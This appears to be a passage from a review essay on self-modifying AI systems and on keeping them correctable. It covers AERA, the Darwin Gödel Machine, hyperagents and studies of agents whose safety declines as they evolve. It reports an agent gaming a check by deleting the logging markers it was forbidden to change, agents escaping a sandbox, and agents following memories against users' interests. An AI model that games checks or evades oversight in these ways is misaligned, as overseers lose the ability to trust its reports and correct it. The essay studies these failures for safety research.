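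One example is a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. Corrections sometimes reduce its reward, so it gradually gives them less weight. It keeps improving at its task and still runs the procedure for learning from people, but corrections now have little effect on it. The system shows no obvious resistance to correction, and a test of its present behaviour might find nothing wrong.

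They illustrate this with a small experiment on artificial data. They trained one classifier until the total size of its training steps reached a fixed limit and let another continue past that limit. Then they gave both the same limited correction.

| | Stopped at the limit | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Total step size | 2.40 | 5.76 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% | 37.0% |
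| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

The averages differ in the direction expected from the theory, but the differences are small and the ranges overlap heavily. The experiment also did not involve self-modification. Both classifiers had the same hypothesis class throughout, and so the same capacity, and one just trained for longer. The experiment is at most a toy illustration, which is how Wang and colleagues present it.

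A more basic problem is that a limit on capacity can guarantee learnability without making a system correctable. The easiest way to satisfy the limit is to shrink the hypothesis class to a single rule, which makes learning trivial and correction impossible. A teachable system therefore needs a minimum capacity as well as a maximum. The 2026 paper warns about systems that lose the ability to represent ideas such as consent or deception, but the 2025 theorem only guards against classes that grow too large.

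Limited capacity also does not ensure that a system keeps learning in practice. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks of fixed size on thousands of tasks, and the networks became much worse at learning new ones. The 2026 paper rightly cites this research as a real example of lost teachability. But the research also shows that a learner can fail while the theorem's condition holds, because the theorem assumes that the learner can still find the best rule in its class.

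A system can learn from people without accepting their corrections. It could learn to predict exactly what its overseers want and use this knowledge to avoid being caught. People can also correct a system that has stopped learning, by restoring an earlier copy or switching it off, provided they still control it. Mathematical results about whether a system can learn therefore don't establish whether people can correct it.

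The proposal to test correctability directly does not depend on the theorem. Before accepting a rewrite, engineers could give a copy of the new system a fixed set of corrections and check whether its behaviour also changes in new situations. They could also reserve part of a network for corrections and keep ordinary training from using it. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance somewhat, and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance. A capable system might accept corrections during the test and resist them afterwards, so passing would be evidence of correctability rather than proof.

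These tests need the same protection as the two gates. The 2026 paper suggests keeping the gate in separate software or hardware that the system cannot edit, and requiring outside approval for each rewrite. This would work somewhat like the tank's clipping device, but somebody would still have to keep it out of the system's reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also could not edit the software that isolated them from the internet, but they got out through flaws in it.

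## What self-modifying systems have done, and how they were kept in check

In 2013 Bas Steunebrink was building a Gödel machine, but by 2016 he was working on an approach that didn't need its proofs. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that Steunebrink thought designers couldn't describe the real world accurately enough for a proof or foresee every environment a machine would enter. He proposed controlling a self-modifying system by teaching and testing it as it grew.

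### Teaching instead of proving

In Steunebrink's proposal, "experience-based AI", the system starts from a seed and changes itself in small steps, without first reasoning about whether each is safe. His slides for a 2017 workshop, which share their title with the report by Nivel and colleagues, list five requirements. Each change must be very small, must add to what is there instead of overwriting it, and must be tentative at first. The system must also rate the change over time and be able to undo it. AERA works roughly like this when it adds a small model, scores that model's predictions and deletes it if too many fail.

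Steunebrink gives more of the responsibility to the system's teachers than to its programmers. The teachers decide what to teach and in what order, then test what the system has understood. Depending on the results, they move on, teach the lesson again or return to the design stage. They also test under pressure whether the system keeps to its constraints. They must finish all this before what the slides call the "deadline of control", when the system could stop people from switching it off. Steunebrink thinks only the system can control itself after that, so its values must already be stable.

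AERA is evidence that people can build such a system and that it can learn a task. But Kumar describes plans and reports no results, and AERA's interview experiment did not test whether the system would keep to a constraint under pressure. To test the proposal, researchers could teach a system never to read private files, then give it tasks that are much easier if it reads them. They would need to use situations its teachers had not prepared it for, repeat the test after the system had changed itself many times, and compare the system with a fixed learner given the same lessons.

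Small, reversible changes make mistakes easier to find and correct, but undoing a change to the program does not undo what the system did in the meantime. Ratings are also a poor guide to rare failures, since a change that causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses has a 98% chance of causing none in its first 200.

### Is a system that models itself easier to predict?

Thórisson told MIRI that a system like AERA should be more predictable than hand-written software. Large hand-written programs contain mistakes that appear only when a particular internal state coincides with a particular situation, and there are too many combinations to test. Such programs also cannot examine how they reach their goals. A system that can inspect and model itself could find and correct its own inconsistencies. Thórisson compares this predictability to knowing that one's grandmother almost certainly would not rob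 a bank. He also points out that people can look inside software, which they cannot do with a human.

The grandmother example doesn't support his claim very well. Her family can predict her because they have a good model of her, whether or not she has a good model of herself. A system's self-model helps people predict it only if the model is accurate and they can read it. AERA has an advantage over neural networks here because its knowledge is explicit code that people can read, but a hand-written program can be readable too.

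Thórisson gave MIRI no measurements, and he stressed that his group was still in the middle of the research. A fair test would compare AERA with a hand-written program that was about equally good at the same task. Observers would study both, predict what each would do in unfamiliar situations, and count how often they were right. They would have to repeat the test after AERA had learned more, since a system may become harder to predict as it grows.

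### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also replaced proofs with experience, but they used automatic tests where Steunebrink wanted teachers. Their system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, starts with one simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Have a separate language model read the records of the parent's tests and suggest an improvement.
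3. Have the parent write that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05. A childless agent that solves only a fifth gets almost the same. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has hardly explored, in case they lead to something better.

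An agent can edit its own Python code, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. It cannot edit the language models' weights, the benchmark, the loop that chooses parents and keeps the archive, or the step that suggests improvements. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies a version of the interpreter argument here, treating the agents' code as stored data and the models and test results as outside resources. If those resources stay fixed, one fixed program can reproduce the whole process.

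Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and had a language model choose among them.

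The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest | 23.0% | 14.0% |

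When the first agent made all the changes, the system still achieved about 60% of the full improvement on each benchmark, so most of the gain did not require self-modification. But self-modification improved the results, and it raised the share of new agents on SWE-bench that could still edit code from 32.5% to about 51%. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not just luck.

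Some improvements depended on the language model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%. With the same model, the first Polyglot agent scored 35.6% and the best one only 36.8%.

### How an agent got round a check

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its language model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, although it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers made the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool.

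The highest possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 by detecting and removing invented results. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had deleted the code that added the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The check then had nothing to find, but the model still tended to invent results.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agent, and they found that this sort of cheating was more common when the program was not hidden. The agent could not edit the scoring program, but the program relied on evidence produced by code that the agent *could* edit. To protect a check, designers must also protect the evidence it uses. This applies to Thórisson's proposal too, because a system's record of its own operation is reliable only if the system cannot tamper with it. In AERA, the fixed executive keeps that record.

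The researchers caught the problem by reading the agent's changes in the archive. They also ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit, and found no sign of malicious behaviour. These precautions were enough for agents built on the models of the time, but the attack on Hugging Face shows the risk of relying on a sandbox alone.

### Better ways to choose and change agents

Later systems mostly kept the language model frozen and improved the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such systems, reports a theorem that the machine could, under certain assumptions, imitate a Gödel machine if it had exact values for how productive each agent's descendants would be. In practice, it has to estimate these values from the descendants it has already tested. According to *Self-Improvements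 in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the information an agent receives before it edits itself. Earlier systems typically showed the agent one failed attempt. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, the agent may instead see two of its own attempts at different tasks, which helps it distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure. It may also see how an agent from another line of descent handled a task it also attempted.

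They compared their method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, giving each the same language model and 200 task evaluations. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley version 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%. The SWE-bench difference between the two methods is only three tasks, and the cost of the experiments limited repeat runs.

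The Polyglot result is more impressive because the Mendel agent also scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 tasks. The researchers then tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. A model with frozen weights can therefore become much more capable when the program around it improves. Astra also did so on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, but here an agent wrote the improvements.

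Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without network access. They did not do a dedicated safety audit of the resulting agents, so the higher scores don't show whether those agents were as safe as the first one.

### Changing the part that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed step for suggesting improvements was written for coding, so people have to rewrite it to use the system for anything else. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make this unnecessary in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program with a part that does tasks and a part that can modify the whole program, including its own code.

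The researchers tested this on two tasks other than ordinary coding. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it had to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that the robot learns to move as intended. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
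|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would get about half the decisions right. The full system's lead over the version that people had adapted was also not statistically significant. But the hyperagents did about as well without anyone adapting them to each task, and reducing that dependence on designers is one of the constructivists' main aims.

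Zhang and colleagues then used modifying parts that had developed on these two tasks to build agents for a third, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. With 50 attempts, the original modifying part typically made no progress, while the evolved ones produced much better graders. The evolved parts had acquired methods that were useful for more than one task, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance.

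This is good evidence that self-modification can improve a system's ability to adapt to an unfamiliar task. It doesn't show that the system must keep modifying itself when given a new task, because the researchers held the evolved modifying part fixed during this test. Like the learning rule Disco57, that part was found by a search and then worked on new problems without changing. The researchers also chose all three tasks and decided how to score them. They say their results do not establish unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

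### Systems that train themselves

Some systems do change their weights. In Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. AgentGen generates simulated environments and planning tasks for an agent to train on. SEAgent, which operates a computer, identifies where it recently failed and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. In all three, the system influences what it learns, but programmers still set its learning rule. They are closer to AlphaZero, which generated its own training games, than to a system that rewrites its learning rule.

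In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained by these methods and found that they generally became less safe. During a 200-step Absolute Zero training run, the researchers checked responses to harmful requests every ten steps and found that safety gradually declined. SEAgent lost its ability to refuse some harmful instructions and began clicking on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided. A short course of later safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

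This could happen even if the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Comparing the model before and after training does not show that its choice of tasks caused the change, since extra training on coding might weaken safety no matter who chose the problems. To find out, researchers would need to give another copy of the model the same amount of training on tasks that people chose.

### Safety lost without changing the weights

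Shao and colleagues found that a system with frozen weights can also become less safe. They tested a coding agent that spent three rounds on SWE-bench and wrote down strategies that had worked, and a program called AFlow that searched for the best sequence of steps for solving coding problems. The researchers then asked both systems for harmful code. They also tried simple remedies, telling the first to treat its notes as references and the second to consider safety when choosing among answers.

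| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Sequence of steps | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's new sequence generated three answers and combined them into one, which is a sensible way to solve ordinary coding problems. When the request was for malicious software, however, the sequence tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. AFlow and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep changes that raise a score on coding tasks. If refusing harmful requests does not affect that score, the selection process does nothing to preserve refusals.

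Memory could also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved acceptably for more than 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour had become much worse. An overseer who checked only the first 50 rounds would have missed the problem.

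The researchers also tested seven leading models of 2025 on 40 cases, using memories they had written themselves. Several models, including GPT-5, followed past successes against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none did so. Because the researchers wrote these memories to mislead, the figures measure how vulnerable the models were, not how often such memories would arise in ordinary use.

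New tools were another source of risk. Agents that wrote tools for one task and reused them in another acted unsafely in about 65% of the tests. When the agents considered adopting outside software that contained hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7% of the time. Telling it to check for danger first raised this to 69%, but it still accepted almost a third of the malicious programs.

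### When people and models improve the next model

AI companies also use their models to develop new ones. A model that does this is not modifying itself, because it is helping to build a different model. But the whole company, including its staff and models, can be treated as one system that modifies itself. That system can change its models' weights, structure and learning rules, so it is far freer to change itself than the Darwin Gödel Machine or a hyperagent. Drexler's services would work similarly, with some systems developing others.

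One way to measure how far this has gone would be to estimate the share of a company's AI research and development that its models lead. An estimate made with the company's own models would not be independent, but outside researchers could check it by rating a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

One way to measure how much control people have kept would be to plant errors in the models' work and record how often reviewers find them, and whether they do so before the company uses the results. This would be more useful than even an accurate percentage of the work led by models. People might have more control if a model led a quarter of the work and they checked every important result than if it led a tenth and nobody could understand that work.

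| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Who could change the fixed parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERA | small models in its memory | executive and top-level goals | its programmers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agents' code | weights, benchmark, selection loop, step that suggests improvements | researchers, except for the weights, which belonged to AI companies |
| Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines | the agents' code | weights, tasks and search procedure | researchers |
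| Hyperagents | the agents' code, including the part that makes changes | weights, scoring and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | researchers, except for the weights, which belonged to AI companies |
| Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent | training tasks and, through training, weights | learning rule and network structure | researchers |
| Agents with growing memories or tools | notes or tools | weights | developers |
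| AFlow | sequence of steps | weights, coding tasks and search procedure | researchers |
| AI company using its own models | potentially every part of the next model | nothing permanently | the company's staff, with growing help from the models |
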